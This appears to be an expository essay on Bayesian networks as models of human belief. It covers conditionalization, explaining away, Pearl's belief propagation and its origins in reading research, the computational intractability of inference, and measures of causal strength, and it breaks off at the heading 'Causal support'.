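# What Bayesian Networks Contribute to Models of Human Belief

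## Degrees of belief, Bayes' rule and Bayesian networks

A Bayesian network is a diagram in which arrows join variables, together with probabilities that specify how each variable depends on the ones pointing to it. A computer can use these to work out how evidence about one variable should change belief about the rest, such as how a patient's symptoms should change a doctor's opinion about several possible diseases. The computer scientist Judea Pearl developed the method in the 1980s, partly from ideas about how people read. Psychologists adopted it as a model of human belief around 2000, and economists followed from 2016, according to *Mental Models of Causal Structure in Economics and Psychology* (Ambuehl, Bhui and Thysen, 2026), a survey of both literatures.

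Bayes' rule, which is two centuries older than Bayesian networks, covers the case of one hypothesis and one piece of evidence. Most beliefs don't come in such pairs. A woman whose colleague misses a meeting will suspect that the trains have failed or that he is ill. If she then hears that the trains have failed, she worries less about his health, even though the trains have no effect on it. She can't tell from a formula for one hypothesis and one piece of evidence which of her other beliefs to revise, or in which direction. A Bayesian network is a proposed way to keep track of these revisions.

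### Credences and how evidence changes them

A credence is a degree of belief in a proposition, expressed as a number from 0 (certainly false) to 1 (certainly true). Bayesians hold that a person's credences should obey the laws of probability. For example, if exactly one of several alternatives must be true, her credences in them should add up to 1. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* sets out an old argument for this view based on betting. Suppose somebody has credence 0.75 in a claim and 0.30 in its negation, and will pay for bets accordingly. She pays $75 for a ticket worth $100 if the claim is true and $30 for a ticket worth $100 if it is false. She has spent $105 and will collect $100 whether or not the claim is true. Critics reply that a confident person may dislike betting, and that losing money is a practical problem which does not prove that her beliefs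 are faulty. Some Bayesians therefore prefer an argument from accuracy, which says that for any credences that break the laws of probability, there are others that come closer to the truth however things turn out.

A credence can also be conditional on a supposition. The probability of H given E, written P(H | E), is the probability that both hold divided by the probability of E. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayes' Theorem* (2003) illustrates this with American deaths. About 2.4 million of the 275 million Americans alive on January 1, 2000 died that year, so the probability of death for a randomly chosen American was about 0.009. Of the 16.6 million who were 75 or older, 1.36 million died, so the probability of death given that age was about 0.082.

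Suppose someone has credence 0.009 that a certain J. Doe died in 2000, and then learns that Doe was over 75, and nothing else. Conditionalization is the rule that her new credence in a hypothesis should equal her old credence in it given the evidence, here 0.082. The credence before the evidence is the prior and the credence after it is the posterior. To apply the rule, she sets her credence to zero in every possibility the evidence rules out and scales up her credences in the remaining possibilities by a common factor until they sum to 1. Using a common factor preserves their ratios, so if she thought one remaining possibility twice as likely as another, she still does. This seems right, since the evidence was compatible with both and gave her no reason to shift credence between them.

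Bayes' rule follows from the definition of conditional probability in two lines. The probability that H and E both hold is P(H | E) × P(E), and it is equally P(E | H) × P(H). Set the two equal, divide, and the result is

P(H | E) = P(E | H) × P(H) / P(E).

The algebra behind Bayes' rule is simple, but it makes it practical to calculate the probability that a patient is ill given a positive test. People who disagree about whether a patient is ill can often agree on what proportion of ill patients test positive, because a laboratory can measure it.

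Two rival hypotheses are easier to compare using odds. The posterior odds equal the prior odds multiplied by the likelihood ratio, which is how much more probable the evidence is if the hypothesis is true than if it is false. Griffiths, Kemp and Tenenbaum, in *Bayesian models of cognition*, use the example of two coins, one fair and one that lands heads 90% of the time. Someone picks a coin at random and throws ten heads in a row. Each head is 0.9/0.5 = 1.8 times as probable with the biased coin, so the likelihood ratio for ten heads is 1.8 to the tenth power, or about 357. Since the prior odds were even, the posterior odds are also about 357 to 1 for the biased coin. Five heads and five tails would have given odds of about 165 to 1 for the fair coin. The prior also matters a good deal. If the thrower had started with a credence of only 0.01 in the biased coin, the same ten heads would have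 raised it to about 0.78. Bayesians disagree about where priors should come from. Some allow any prior that obeys the laws of probability, while others want credence spread evenly over the alternatives unless there is a reason to do otherwise.

Conditionalization requires the evidence to be certain, and often it isn't. The philosopher Richard Jeffrey imagined a gambler who glances at a dark sky and becomes more confident, though not sure, that the racecourse will be muddy, which would suit a horse called Mudrunner. Jeffrey's rule handles such cases by averaging. If the glance moves her credence in mud (E) to q, her new credence in a Mudrunner win (H) should be q × P(H | E) + (1 − q) × P(H | not E), with both conditional probabilities unchanged. If she gives Mudrunner a 0.5 chance on mud and 0.1 on dry ground, a rise from 0.2 to 0.7 in her credence in mud lifts her credence in a win from 0.18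 to 0.38. When q is 1, the rule reduces to ordinary conditionalization. In *Updating beliefs in light of uncertain evidence*, Zhao and Osherson asked people for probability estimates in stories of this kind to test whether they hold the conditional probabilities fixed, and found that they roughly follow the rule.

### From one enormous table to a network

To be ready for any evidence, a thinker would need a credence for every combination of the facts she cares about. There are 2^n combinations of n yes-or-no variables, and because the credences must sum to 1, she needs 2^n − 1 separate numbers. Three variables require 7 numbers, and ten require 1,023. Thirty variables, which is not many for a doctor or a car mechanic, require more than a billion. Someone who saw a new case every second would need about 34 years to see an average of one case per combination. Updating these credences would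 also be impractical, since each update means adding up hundreds of millions of them.

A Bayesian network gets rid of most of these numbers. It consists of variables joined by arrows that never lead back to their starting point, and each variable has a probability distribution given its direct predecessors, or "parents". The philosopher Glymour, in *Learning, prediction and causal Bayes nets*, uses a small example: smoking causes yellow teeth and smoking causes lung cancer, with no arrow between teeth and cancer. For any three variables whatever, it is true that

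P(smoking, cancer, teeth) = P(smoking) × P(cancer | smoking) × P(teeth | smoking, cancer).

The diagram adds an assumption. Once it is settled whether a person smokes, cancer has no further bearing on the colour of her teeth, so the last factor shrinks to P(teeth | smoking). The network needs five numbers where the full table needs seven. The general formula, the factorization, is

P(x1, …, xn) = ∏ P(xi | parents of xi),

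that is, one factor for each variable, and each factor mentions only that variable and its parents.

A saving of two numbers is small, but it grows quickly with more variables. If no variable has more than three parents, each one needs at most eight numbers, and thirty variables need at most 240. People can also learn these numbers from experience, for example by noticing how often smokers have yellow teeth. All of the saving comes from the missing arrows. Each missing arrow represents an assumption that some dependence does not exist, and if that assumption is false, the network will give wrong answers.

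Bayesian networks cannot contain loops, though many real relationships are circular. For example, people spend more when they earn more, and they earn more when others spend. Ambuehl and colleagues explain that the usual remedy is to unroll the loop in time, so that this month's income affects next month's spending, which in turn affects income.

The factors can be short because of the Markov condition: given its direct causes, a variable is independent of all other variables except its direct and indirect effects. In a chain X→Y→Z, X and Z are independent given Y. Suppose rain causes accidents only by making roads wet. Then a driver who already knows that the road is wet learns nothing more about her risk of an accident from hearing that rain made it wet. Psychologists have repeatedly tested whether people's reasoning follows this condition, and often it does not.

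### Watching and meddling

Glymour's example is a common cause, X←Y→Z, in which smoking (Y) causes both yellow teeth (X) and lung cancer (Z). Suppose, with invented figures, that 20% of people smoke, that 60% of smokers and 10% of everyone else have yellow teeth, and that 10% of smokers and 1% of everyone else have lung cancer. The credence that a stranger has lung cancer should then be 0.028. If his teeth are yellow, the credence that he smokes rises from 0.2 to 0.6, and the credence that he has cancer rises to 0.064. If his teeth are white, the credence in smoking falls to 0.1 and the credence in cancer to 0.019. But if he has already said that he smokes, the credence in cancer is 0.10 whatever the color of his teeth.

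Observational data cannot distinguish between some causal theories. Suppose somebody believes that yellow teeth cause people to smoke and that smoking then causes cancer, which gives the chain teeth→smoking→cancer. If 20% of people have yellow teeth, and 60% of those people smoke compared with 10% of everyone else, the chain can produce exactly the same table of joint probabilities as the common cause, teeth←smoking→cancer. Such a match is possible whatever the numbers, because the first two factors are P(smoking) × P(teeth | smoking) in the common cause and P(teeth) × P(smoking | teeth) in the chain, and these products are equal by Bayes' rule. No quantity of passively collected health records can therefore separate the two theories. Verma and Pearl proved in 1990 that two diagrams are equivalent in this way if and only if they have the same links, ignoring the arrowheads, and the same places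 where arrows from two unlinked causes meet at a variable. The chain and the common cause have the same links and no such meeting places. A common effect, X→Y←Z, does have one, so observation can in principle distinguish it from the other two.

The two theories predict different results when someone intervenes. An intervention sets a variable from outside, which removes every arrow into that variable in the diagram and leaves the other arrows in place. Glymour imagines a programme that makes everybody brush daily with stain-removing paste. If smoking is the common cause, the paste removes the arrow from smoking to teeth. The factor P(teeth | smoking) drops out, everybody's teeth are white, and the rate of lung cancer stays at 0.028. Under the odd theory, no arrow points to teeth, so none is removed, and whitening everybody's teeth should reduce smoking to 10% and the rate of cancer to 0.019.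 A single large trial of the toothpaste would therefore show which theory is right, which the records could not do.

Pearl writes P(cancer | do(white teeth)) for the probability of cancer after an intervention that makes teeth white, to distinguish it from P(cancer | white teeth), the probability after observing white teeth. In a causal Bayesian network, arrows stand for direct causal influence, so the network can be used to predict both probabilities. A plain Bayesian network is only guaranteed to give the probability after an observation, and a network with its arrows reversed may give it just as well. Economists rely on the same distinction when they look for chance events that resemble interventions. Ambuehl and colleagues mention the American draft lottery, which sent men into the army by chance rather than through the usual causes of military service, such as social background.

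### Two causes competing for one effect

The colleague's absence from his meeting is a common effect, with arrows into it from both train failure and illness. Calculating its probability requires a rule for how the two causes combine. A popular choice is noisy-OR, under which each present cause has its own independent chance of producing the effect, so the effect fails to occur only if every present cause fails to produce it. If two causes are present and each has a 0.8 probability of producing the effect, the probability that neither does is 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04, so the effect occurs with probability 0.96. An effect with ten possible causes would ordinarily require 1,024 probabilities, one for each combination of causes, but noisy-OR requires only ten, one for each cause.

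Suppose train failure and illness are independent, each with a prior of 0.1 and a strength of 0.8, and nothing else keeps the man away. There are four possibilities.

| Trains failed | Colleague ill | Prior | Chance of absence | Prior × chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | 0.01 | 0.96 | 0.0096 |
| yes | no | 0.09 | 0.80 | 0.0720 |
| no | yes | 0.09 | 0.80 | 0.0720 |
| no | no | 0.81 | 0 | 0 |

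The last column adds up to 0.1536, which is the probability that he is absent. He is ill in the first and third rows, which contribute 0.0816, so once she knows he is absent, her credence that he is ill should be 0.0816/0.1536, or about 0.53. Suppose she then learns that the trains failed. This rules out the two lower rows. The remaining rows add up to 0.0816, of which only 0.0096 comes from the row where he is ill, so her credence that he is ill falls to 0.0096/0.0816, or about 0.12. This is an example of explaining away, in which learning that one cause of a known effect was present lowers the credence in another cause. If she had instead learned that the trains were running, her credence that he was ill would have risen to 1, because illness would have been the only remaining explanation for his absence.

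The credence doesn't fall all the way back to 0.1, because absence is still a little more probable with both causes at work than with the trains alone (0.96 against 0.80, a likelihood ratio of 1.2). Before anyone noticed the absence, news about the trains would not have changed the credence in illness. Once the absence is known, the same news lowers it sharply. No fixed strength of association between trains and illness could reproduce that change. The calculation used only the ordinary rules of probability, together with the information in the diagram that the two causes are independent until their effect is known.

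Explaining away depends on how the causes combine. According to Ambuehl and colleagues, it occurs when the presence of one cause reduces the likelihood ratio that the effect provides for the other. This happens when either cause can substitute for the other, but if the effect depends on the causes acting together, learning that one is present may instead raise the credence in the other. For example, if the priors are still 0.1 and the effect has probability 0.8 when both causes are present and 0.1 otherwise, seeing the effect raises the credence in one cause only to about 0.16. Learning that the other was present raises it further, to 0.47.

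Some well-known puzzles have the same structure. Ambuehl and colleagues describe a university that admits students either for ability or because their parents donate. Ability and family wealth may be unrelated in the population, yet among the admitted students wealth is evidence against ability. In the Monty Hall problem, a contestant picks one of three doors, and the host, who knows where the car is, opens another door to show a goat. Which door he opens is a common effect of the contestant's choice and the car's position. If she picks the first door, he is certain to open the third when the car is behind the second, but has only an even chance of opening it when the car is behind the first. So if he opens the third, the odds are two to one in favour of switching.

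Explaining away also exposes a weakness in Jeffrey's rule. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports an example from the philosopher Jonathan Weisberg in which someone glances at a jelly bean and grows more confident that it is red. If she then learns that the lighting is tricky, she should lose some of that confidence, although the same news before the glance would have made no difference. Jeffrey's rule cannot produce this result because it leaves the probability of tricky lighting unchanged, both given that the bean is red and given that it is not. If the bean's colour and the lighting were independent before the glance, they therefore stay independent after it. A Bayesian network can represent the case if it includes a third variable, the bean's reddish look, with arrows into it from the bean's colour and from the lighting. But the thinker then needs credences about how things look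 to her, and Jeffrey's rule was attractive partly because it did not require them.

### What "people are Bayesian" might mean

The slogan can make at least three claims, and evidence for one of them may be no evidence at all for another.

Bayes' rule can be a claim about how people ought to revise their beliefs. Experiments on human subjects don't bear directly on this claim. If someone worried about a late colleague hears that the trains failed and stays just as worried, a defender of the norm will say that she has made a mistake. The relevant arguments are philosophical, such as the argument that people who violate the rule can be led into bets that guarantee a loss.

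The claim that a Bayesian network models human belief can be about people's judgments alone. On this reading, people who are given the evidence will report credences close to those the network yields, which can be tested. A subject who answers 0.3 in the example above, where the network yields 0.12, has moved in the right direction but not far enough. Her answer doesn't yet show how she reached it.

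A Bayesian network model can also be a claim that people store something like variables, arrows and credences in their heads and work through steps that amount to probabilistic inference. A match between the model's answers and people's answers is weak evidence for this, because very different procedures can produce the same answers. The pattern of people's errors and the time they take are likely to be more informative.

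Rescorla (2024), in *Bayesianism*, divides the uses of the theory a little differently, into evaluation, guidance and description. Guidance covers deliberate calculation with Bayes' rule, which analysts used to find the wreck of an Air France jet in the Atlantic. His "description" covers both the outward match and the inner workings. He also points out that the claim need not be about whole persons. Someone's visual system might combine its evidence almost as Bayes' rule requires, even if she gets a probability badly wrong when asked for one.

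Cognitive scientists usually sort these matters using a scheme from the vision researcher David Marr, who in 1982 distinguished three levels at which an information-processing system can be explained. For a pocket calculator doing addition, the computational level specifies the problem, adding numbers, and the right answer, their sum. The algorithmic level describes the steps, such as adding the units first and carrying the one. The implementation level describes the circuits. A computational-level model of the mind therefore specifies what problem the mind solves and what the right answer is, but not the steps used to reach it.

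Most Bayesian models of thought are at the computational level, which means they describe the problem the mind solves rather than the steps it takes. Griffiths and colleagues grant that such a theory is unlikely to predict that a response takes 450 milliseconds, or that it slows down when the stimulus moves to another part of the visual field. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science concedes that people probably don't compute Bayes' rule explicitly whenever they draw a conclusion from incomplete evidence. It says that a model that fits people's behaviour well still shows psychologists what the mental steps must produce, whatever those steps are. One way to look for the steps is to build a rational process model, which would reach the right answer with enough resources and make predictable errors without them. Even if the mind does carry out Bayesian inference, the brain need not represent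 probabilities as explicit numbers. According to Rescorla, on current theories of how neurons might carry out such inference, a system can assign probability 0.6 to a hypothesis without a symbol for 0.6, because the state of the neurons encodes it implicitly.

One can accept a claim about how people ought to reason and still doubt that they actually reason that way. Sloman and Lagnado (2015) take roughly this position in *Causality in Thought*, a review of research on reasoning, judgment and decision-making. They endorse causal Bayesian networks as the best available standard for causal inference and a productive guide to building theories, but consider them an incomplete account of how people think about causes.

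## Pearl's message-passing network and its debt to psychology

Pearl took the idea for his first algorithm from a psychologist's account of reading. In 1976 David Rumelhart, at the University of California, San Diego, wrote a technical report arguing that readers work on letters, words, grammar and meaning at the same time, and that progress on each helps with the others. A reader who uses the clear letters to identify a word can then use the word to identify a smudged letter. *Interactive Activation and Mutual Constraint Satisfaction in Perception and Cognition* (McClelland, Mirman and colleagues, 2014) reproduces one of his illustrations, in which the same handwritten shape reads as "went" in one sentence and as "event" in another.

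Rumelhart borrowed part of the design from HEARSAY, an early speech-recognition program. He imagined a blackboard that holds probability estimates for candidate letters, words and phrases. Specialised processes read the blackboard in parallel and adjust the estimates. If a word starts with C and ends with T, a process that stores vocabulary raises the probability that the middle letter is A, because CAT is a familiar word. The probability of CAT rises further if the reader has just seen a picture of a cat.

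In this arrangement, a higher credence in the A supports CAT and a higher credence in CAT supports the A, so the two could push each other towards certainty on almost no evidence. Pearl wanted to know whether many small processes, each communicating only with its neighbours, could avoid this and arrive at exactly the credences that probability theory requires. Pearl's *Reverend Bayes on Inference Engines* (1982) showed that they could, for networks of a simple kind. The paper cites Rumelhart's report as one application among several, and in *Bayesian Networks*, a 1997 encyclopedia entry, Pearl traced the networks directly to the study of reading comprehension. Most AI programs of the early 1980s handled uncertain evidence with improvised rules, and Pearl complained that many researchers had accepted a "myth" that any respectable program must distort or ignore some part of probability theory.

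### Messages from causes and from effects

Computer scientists call Pearl's method belief propagation. The 1982 version works on trees, in which each variable has at most one parent. Each variable has a small processor of its own, which exchanges messages only with the variables directly linked to it. For each value x of the variable, the processor stores two numbers. In Pearl's later notation, π(x) is the probability of x given all the evidence that arrives through its causes, and λ(x) is the probability of the evidence found among its effects if x is the case. The credence in x is

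α × λ(x) × π(x),

where α is whatever constant makes the credences in all the values sum to 1. This is Bayes' rule with π as the prior and λ as the likelihood, applied separately at every variable in the tree.

Kim and Pearl's *A Computational Model for Causal and Diagnostic Reasoning in Inference Systems* (1983) tells the story of a Mr Holmes, who is at work when his neighbour telephones to say that she has heard a burglar alarm from the direction of his house. The causal chain is burglary→alarm→call. Suppose, with invented figures, that the prior probability of a burglary is 0.01, and that the alarm sounds with probability 0.95 if there is a burglary and 0.01 if there isn't. The neighbour calls with probability 0.9 if the alarm sounds and 0.05 if it doesn't, since she sometimes mistakes another noise for it.

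Before the telephone rings, messages travel only from causes to effects. The alarm's processor receives the prior for burglary and computes π(alarm) = 0.01 × 0.95 + 0.99 × 0.01 = 0.0194, which leaves 0.9806 for no alarm. When the call comes, messages travel back from effects to causes.

1. The message from call to alarm is the pair (0.9, 0.05), the probability of a call with and without an alarm.
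2. The alarm's processor multiplies this pair by its own π values and gets 0.0175 and 0.0490. Rescaled to sum to 1, they give a credence of about 0.26 that the alarm sounded.
3. It then works out how probable the call is with and without a burglary. With one, the figure is 0.95 × 0.9 + 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.8575. Without one, it is 0.01 × 0.9 + 0.99 × 0.05 = 0.0585. This pair is the message from alarm to burglary.
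4. The burglary's processor multiplies the pair by 0.01 and 0.99 and rescales. The credence in a burglary rises from 0.01 to about 0.13.

Holmes should still think the alarm probably didn't sound, because alarms are rarer than mistaken calls. The burglary's processor received information about the call only through the two numbers from the alarm, which contained everything relevant to updating the probability of a burglary.

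Now suppose a second neighbour reports a broken window, which is twenty times as probable if there has been a burglary as if there hasn't. The credence in a burglary rises to about 0.75, and the alarm's processor must be updated. Pearl's rule is that a message to a neighbouring processor must leave out whatever that processor contributed. The 0.75 includes the telephone call, which reached the burglary by way of the alarm, so the message to the alarm is instead 0.17, the credence in a burglary based on the prior and the window alone. Combined with the call, this gives a credence of 0.78 in the alarm. If the message were 0.75, the call would count twice and the credence would be 0.98. Further exchanges like this would push it towards 1, which is the danger in Rumelhart's arrangement.

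Pearl (1986), in *Fusion, Propagation, and Structuring in Belief Networks*, warns against this double counting, and adds that Jeffrey's rule double counts when the uncertain evidence came partly from the variable being updated. The paper's own worked example contains the mistake. The testimony so far supports credences of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1 in the guilt of three murder suspects. A fingerprint report then counts slightly in favour of the first suspect's guilt, and a strong alibi counts heavily against it. The paper gives final credences of 0.40, 0.33 and 0.26, but one gets these figures only by multiplying the fingerprint evidence into credences that already include it. Pearl's rules give 0.34, 0.35 and 0.31, which puts the second suspect narrowly ahead.

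On a tree, the messages produced by a new piece of evidence pass through the network once and stop. If the processors work in parallel, this takes time proportional to the longest path in the tree. The order in which they act does not affect the result. Each update takes little computation. For example, a yes-or-no variable with two effects needs 16 multiplications.

Kim and Pearl extended the method to variables with several causes. In their story, Holmes remembers that an earthquake once set off the alarm, and on the drive home he hears on the radio that an earthquake has occurred. The news explains away the alarm and lowers his credence in a burglary. The messages reproduce this because the message the alarm's processor sends to burglary depends on the one it has received from earthquake. Before the neighbour's call, there is no evidence below the alarm, so its message to burglary is the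 pair (1, 1) whatever the news about earthquakes, and the credence in a burglary does not change.

### When evidence comes back by another route

Pearl's guarantee holds only if there is a single route between any two variables. *Bayesian Networks*, a handbook entry by Pearl and Russell, gives an example that breaks this condition. The season affects whether it rains and whether a garden sprinkler is on. Rain and the sprinkler both make the pavement wet, and a wet pavement is slippery. Following the arrows never leads back to the same variable, so this is a proper Bayesian network. But if the direction of the arrows is ignored, there is a route from season to rain to pavement to sprinkler and back to season, which Pearl calls a loop.

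If someone slips, the evidence travels from the pavement up to rain, from rain to season, then down to the sprinkler and back to the pavement. The rule against returning evidence to its source applies to one link at a time, so it doesn't stop evidence that returns by a different route. The pavement's processor then counts its own evidence as independent support from the sprinkler. Pearl warned that, in general, messages may circulate indefinitely and fail to settle on the right credences.

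One of several remedies he considered was to merge rain and sprinkler into a single variable with four values (both, rain only, sprinkler only, neither), which turns the network into a chain. This works for small loops, but merging ten yes-or-no variables would create a variable with 1,024 values. In 1988, Lauritzen and Spiegelhalter developed merging into a general method that converts any network into a tree of clusters.

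Another remedy, conditioning, is to assume a value for a variable on the loop. Assuming the season is dry blocks the route through that variable, and the messages then behave as they would on a tree. The procedure runs once assuming a dry season and again assuming a wet one, then averages the two sets of results, weighting each by the probability of that season given the evidence. Pearl thought this was close to what people do when they reason by cases. But each additional yes-or-no variable held fixed doubles the number of runs. A good choice of variables keeps the number down, but Suermondt and Cooper, in *Probabilistic Inference in Multiply Connected Belief Networks Using Loop Cutsets*, proved that finding the best choice is intractable in general. They offered a quick method that finds a reasonably small set.

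Pearl also mentioned random simulation, which eventually reaches the right answer but is often slow, and the invention of hidden causes, which interested him more. A doctor who knows only that fever, rash and cough tend to occur together has three variables that all depend on one another. If she supposes a disease that causes all three, she can represent them as a tree, with each symptom connected only to the disease. Engineers have since found that passing messages as if the network had no loops often gives good approximate answers even when it does, though there is no general guarantee.

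### What Pearl claimed about people

In 1985 Pearl presented the method to the cognitive scientists who had inspired it, in a paper for the annual meeting of the Cognitive Science Society. The name seems to come from that paper, *Bayesian Networks*. He opened by saying that the work grew out of attempts to devise a computational model of human inference, and he argued from familiar facts about human judgment that the mind holds something like a network.

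People can say quickly and reliably how likely a patient with a given disease is to develop a certain complication, but they hesitate when asked how likely it is that a long list of propositions are all true. A mind that stored one enormous table of joint probabilities would find the second question easier, because the answer would be a single entry, while the first would require adding up a vast number of entries. Pearl concluded that the building blocks of knowledge are probabilities relating a few closely connected propositions.

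Pearl's argument about dependence is more original. People who are reluctant to estimate the probability of A given B can usually say without hesitation whether learning B would change their belief in A, and even whether it still would if they already knew C. Textbooks define independence using numerical probabilities, which implies that people would need the numbers before they could make these judgments. Pearl inferred that the links between propositions are more basic than the numbers, and that people query and update what they know by mentally tracing those links.

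He also argued that reasoning is local. A central program that surveyed the whole network and scheduled every step would be a poor model of people, who have little short-term memory, a narrow focus of attention and difficulty switching quickly between lines of thought. People also recognise scenes and understand sentences so fast that many steps must happen in parallel. Belief propagation is both local and parallel. Because each processor keeps a separate record of the support from each neighbour, the model can trace a conclusion back to its sources, as people do when they explain themselves.

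Pearl's boldest conjecture was that people search so persistently for causes because a hidden cause lets them treat the visible facts as independent of one another, so that inference takes little computation. People readily invent such hidden causes, and his examples include the ego, elementary particles and supreme beings.

The paper bases these arguments on everyday observation and reports no experiments. The point about tables is a reason to doubt that people store a full joint distribution, but many schemes other than Bayesian networks also store knowledge in small pieces. The point about dependence shows that people answer readily, but their answers may be wrong. Someone may say at once that two variables are related when her own causal beliefs imply that they are independent.

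Local, parallel processing is not a reason to prefer Pearl's model over its rivals either. In 1981, Rumelhart and McClelland used the same idea in a neural network called the interactive activation model. If its input is W, O, R and a last letter that could be K or R, the unit for WORK becomes active and strengthens K until R is no longer active. The model has no counterpart to Pearl's rule against returning evidence to its source. McClelland and colleagues concede that details of the early versions made them differ from both ideal inference and human subjects' behaviour, but report that later versions correct this. A reader's success with ambiguous letters therefore can't show which of the two mechanisms she uses.

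### How the networks reached psychology

Pearl's 1985 claim was ambitious because it concerned the steps of thought as well as the answers. Psychologists were slow to respond. Kwisthout, Wareham and van Rooij, in *Bayesian Intractability is not an Ailment that Approximation Can Cure* (2011), searched the proceedings of the Cognitive Science Society, which Pearl had addressed, for the word "Bayesian". They found one symposium and 5 papers in 2000, 12 papers in 2004, and more than 100 papers and posters in 2010. These counts include Bayesian models of every kind, many of which don't use a network, so they are only a rough guide to the spread of Pearl's idea.

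By the time they wrote their handbook entry, Pearl and Russell could cite experiments by Tenenbaum and Griffiths as evidence that the networks capture causal inferences by adults and children. They admitted that nobody had yet designed a version that neurons could plausibly implement, though they saw no obvious obstacle to doing so. Most of the psychologists who followed used the networks as computational-level models and left the message passing aside.

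Philosophers also took part in the exchange. Williamson (2004), in *A Dynamic Interaction Between Machine Learning and the Philosophy of Science*, relates the Markov condition to a principle that Hans Reichenbach defended in the 1950s: if two events are correlated and neither causes the other, they have a common cause, and they are independent once that cause is known. Philosophers had found many counterexamples by the 1980s, but the success of Bayesian networks in computing revived the debate because it seemed to support the principle. Williamson concludes more modestly that even if a network misrepresents the real frequencies, it gives the most noncommittal credences compatible with the causal and probabilistic knowledge used to build it. The network would then be a better guide to what a person with limited knowledge should believe than to how the world is.

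### The cost of getting the right answer

The remedies for loops all require far more computation as networks grow. Gregory Cooper's 1990 proof that exact inference in Bayesian networks is NP-hard helps explain why. If a method's running time grew only as a fixed power of the network's size, it would also give fast methods for thousands of other problems for which no one has found any. Most computer scientists believe that no such method exists.

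The reason is that a network can encode a logical puzzle. Suppose a network has fifty yes-or-no variables with no causes, each as likely to be true as false, and a complicated formula combines them with "and", "or" and "not". Other variables represent the parts of the formula, and a last variable is true exactly when the whole formula is. The probability that this last variable is true is above zero if and only if some combination of the fifty makes the formula true. Computing that probability therefore solves the puzzle, and every known method that works for all formulas has to search an astronomical number of combinations in the worst cases.

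If the mind settles for approximate answers, the problem is still hard whenever the approximation must come with a guarantee, even a very weak one. Dagum and Luby (1993) proved this in *Approximating Probabilistic Inference in Bayesian Belief Networks is NP-Hard*. Suppose a program could estimate any probability in a network, given some evidence, with an error always below one half. One could then take the formula's being true as the evidence and ask for the probability that the variable A is true. If the puzzle has a solution, an estimate of 0.5 or more means the true probability is above zero, so A is true in at least one solution. An estimate below 0.5 means the true probability is below one, so A is false in at least one solution. Fixing A accordingly and repeating with the next variable would solve the puzzle after fifty rounds, so even these crude estimates must be hard to compute in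 general.

Kwisthout and colleagues used results of this kind against a common defense of Bayesian models in cognitive science. Defenders usually admitted that exact inference is too demanding for a brain but replied that people are approximately Bayesian. The letter's main example is finding the most probable explanation, which is the combination of hypotheses with the highest probability given the evidence. Pearl had treated the same task as a model of everyday conviction in *Distributed Revision of Composite Beliefs* (1987). A man who finds the cupboard empty concludes that Mary must have finished the cereal at breakfast, and acts on that story without assigning a credence to each part of it. Finding the most probable explanation is NP-hard, and so is finding one whose probability is close to the highest, or above any fixed threshold, however low.

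Kwisthout and colleagues accept that modellers' approximate programs can run quickly and give good answers, but explain that they do so on some networks and not on others. A theory that people can perform Bayesian inference over any network therefore credits them with more than any fast program, exact or approximate, is likely to achieve. Calling the inference approximate doesn't solve this problem, so the theorist has to specify which networks people can handle.

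One known restriction is on tree width, which measures how far a network is from being a tree. It depends roughly on how many variables one must lump together to remove the loops. Exact inference is feasible even in a large network if the tree width is small and each variable has only a few possible values. Kwisthout (2016), in *The Parameterized Complexity of Approximate Inference in Bayesian Networks*, adds that researchers know much less about when approximation is feasible, and that sampling, a popular proposal for how the mind reduces the computation required, is also intractable in general.

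Kwisthout and colleagues present this as advice to Bayesian modellers, who can follow it in several ways. People's causal beliefs may mostly form chains and trees with few loops, as we would expect if Pearl's conjecture about hidden causes is right. People may also stop before the messages have reached every variable, which saves work but makes their conclusions less accurate. Or the networks in use at any moment may be small. Pearl and Russell suggest that people assemble a network when they need it from a permanent store of general knowledge about things like rain, sprinklers and pavements, use it to work out why this pavement is slippery now, and presumably then discard it. The theorems describe how the work grows with the size of the network, and they give no reason to doubt that someone could handle six variables exactly, even with loops.

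Small networks seem the most promising of these replies, but they leave unsolved the hard problem of how people choose the few variables that matter from everything they know. Pearl and Russell noted that nobody had yet proposed an overall architecture for doing this. The choice affects the answer as much as the arithmetic does. If Holmes leaves earthquakes out of his network, he can calculate quickly and without error, but his credence in a burglary will stay at 0.13 after he hears the news on the radio.

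## Judging from counts whether one thing causes another

Pearl's processors work on a network that somebody has already drawn, but people have to find out for themselves which arrows belong in it. Often they have only counts, such as how many patients recovered with a treatment and how many without it. Psychologists have studied this problem since the 1960s in its simplest form, with one possible cause and one effect. In a typical experiment, participants read that a laboratory injected some mice with a chemical and left others alone. They see how many mice in each group had a certain gene switched on, and then rate whether the chemical causes the gene to switch on.

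### Two measures of strength

The older measure, ΔP, is the difference in the effect's frequency with and without the cause:

ΔP = P(effect | cause) − P(effect | no cause).

In 1997 the psychologist Patricia Cheng objected that ΔP measures association rather than causation. Griffiths and Tenenbaum (2005), in *Structure and strength in causal induction*, illustrate the difference with two experiments, each on 60 injected and 60 uninjected mice. In one, the gene is on in 30 of the uninjected mice and 36 of the injected ones. In the other, it is on in 54 of the uninjected mice and all 60 of the injected ones. ΔP is 0.1 both times. But if the injected mice would otherwise have been like the uninjected ones, one chemical worked on only 6 of the 30 mice it could have affected, and the other worked on all 6 of 6. Cheng's measure, causal power, takes account of this:

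power = ΔP / (1 − P(effect | no cause)).

It comes to 0.2 for one chemical and 1 for the other.

Psychologists then ran experiments to find out which measure people's ratings follow. In *Structure learning in human causal induction* (2000), Tenenbaum and Griffiths argued that both measures estimate the strength of an arrow that is assumed to exist. In the network they share, the effect has two parents, the candidate cause and a "background" that is always present and stands for everything else that can produce the effect. Let b be the strength of the background and s the strength of the cause. Without the cause, the effect has probability b. If strengths simply add, it has probability b + s with the cause. The values of b and s that make the data most probable are those that reproduce the observed frequencies exactly, so the best estimate of s is ΔP. Under noisy-OR, the effect has probability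 b + s(1 − b) with the cause, because the cause makes a difference only when the background has not already produced the effect. Setting this equal to the observed frequency and solving for s gives ΔP/(1 − b), which is causal power. The two camps therefore assumed the same graph and disagreed about how causes combine.

A measure of strength is a poor guide to whether the arrow exists. For smoking and lung cancer, ΔP is only about 0.0008, yet the link is beyond doubt. In a small sample, measured strength can be high even when the link is doubtful. In a 1798 book, the doctor James Currie described a fever outbreak with sixteen patients. He doused seven of them with cold water and all seven recovered, while two of the other nine died. If cold water counts as a cause of recovery, its causal power is 1, the highest possible value. Encouraged, Currie went on to treat hundreds of patients this way.

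### Causal support

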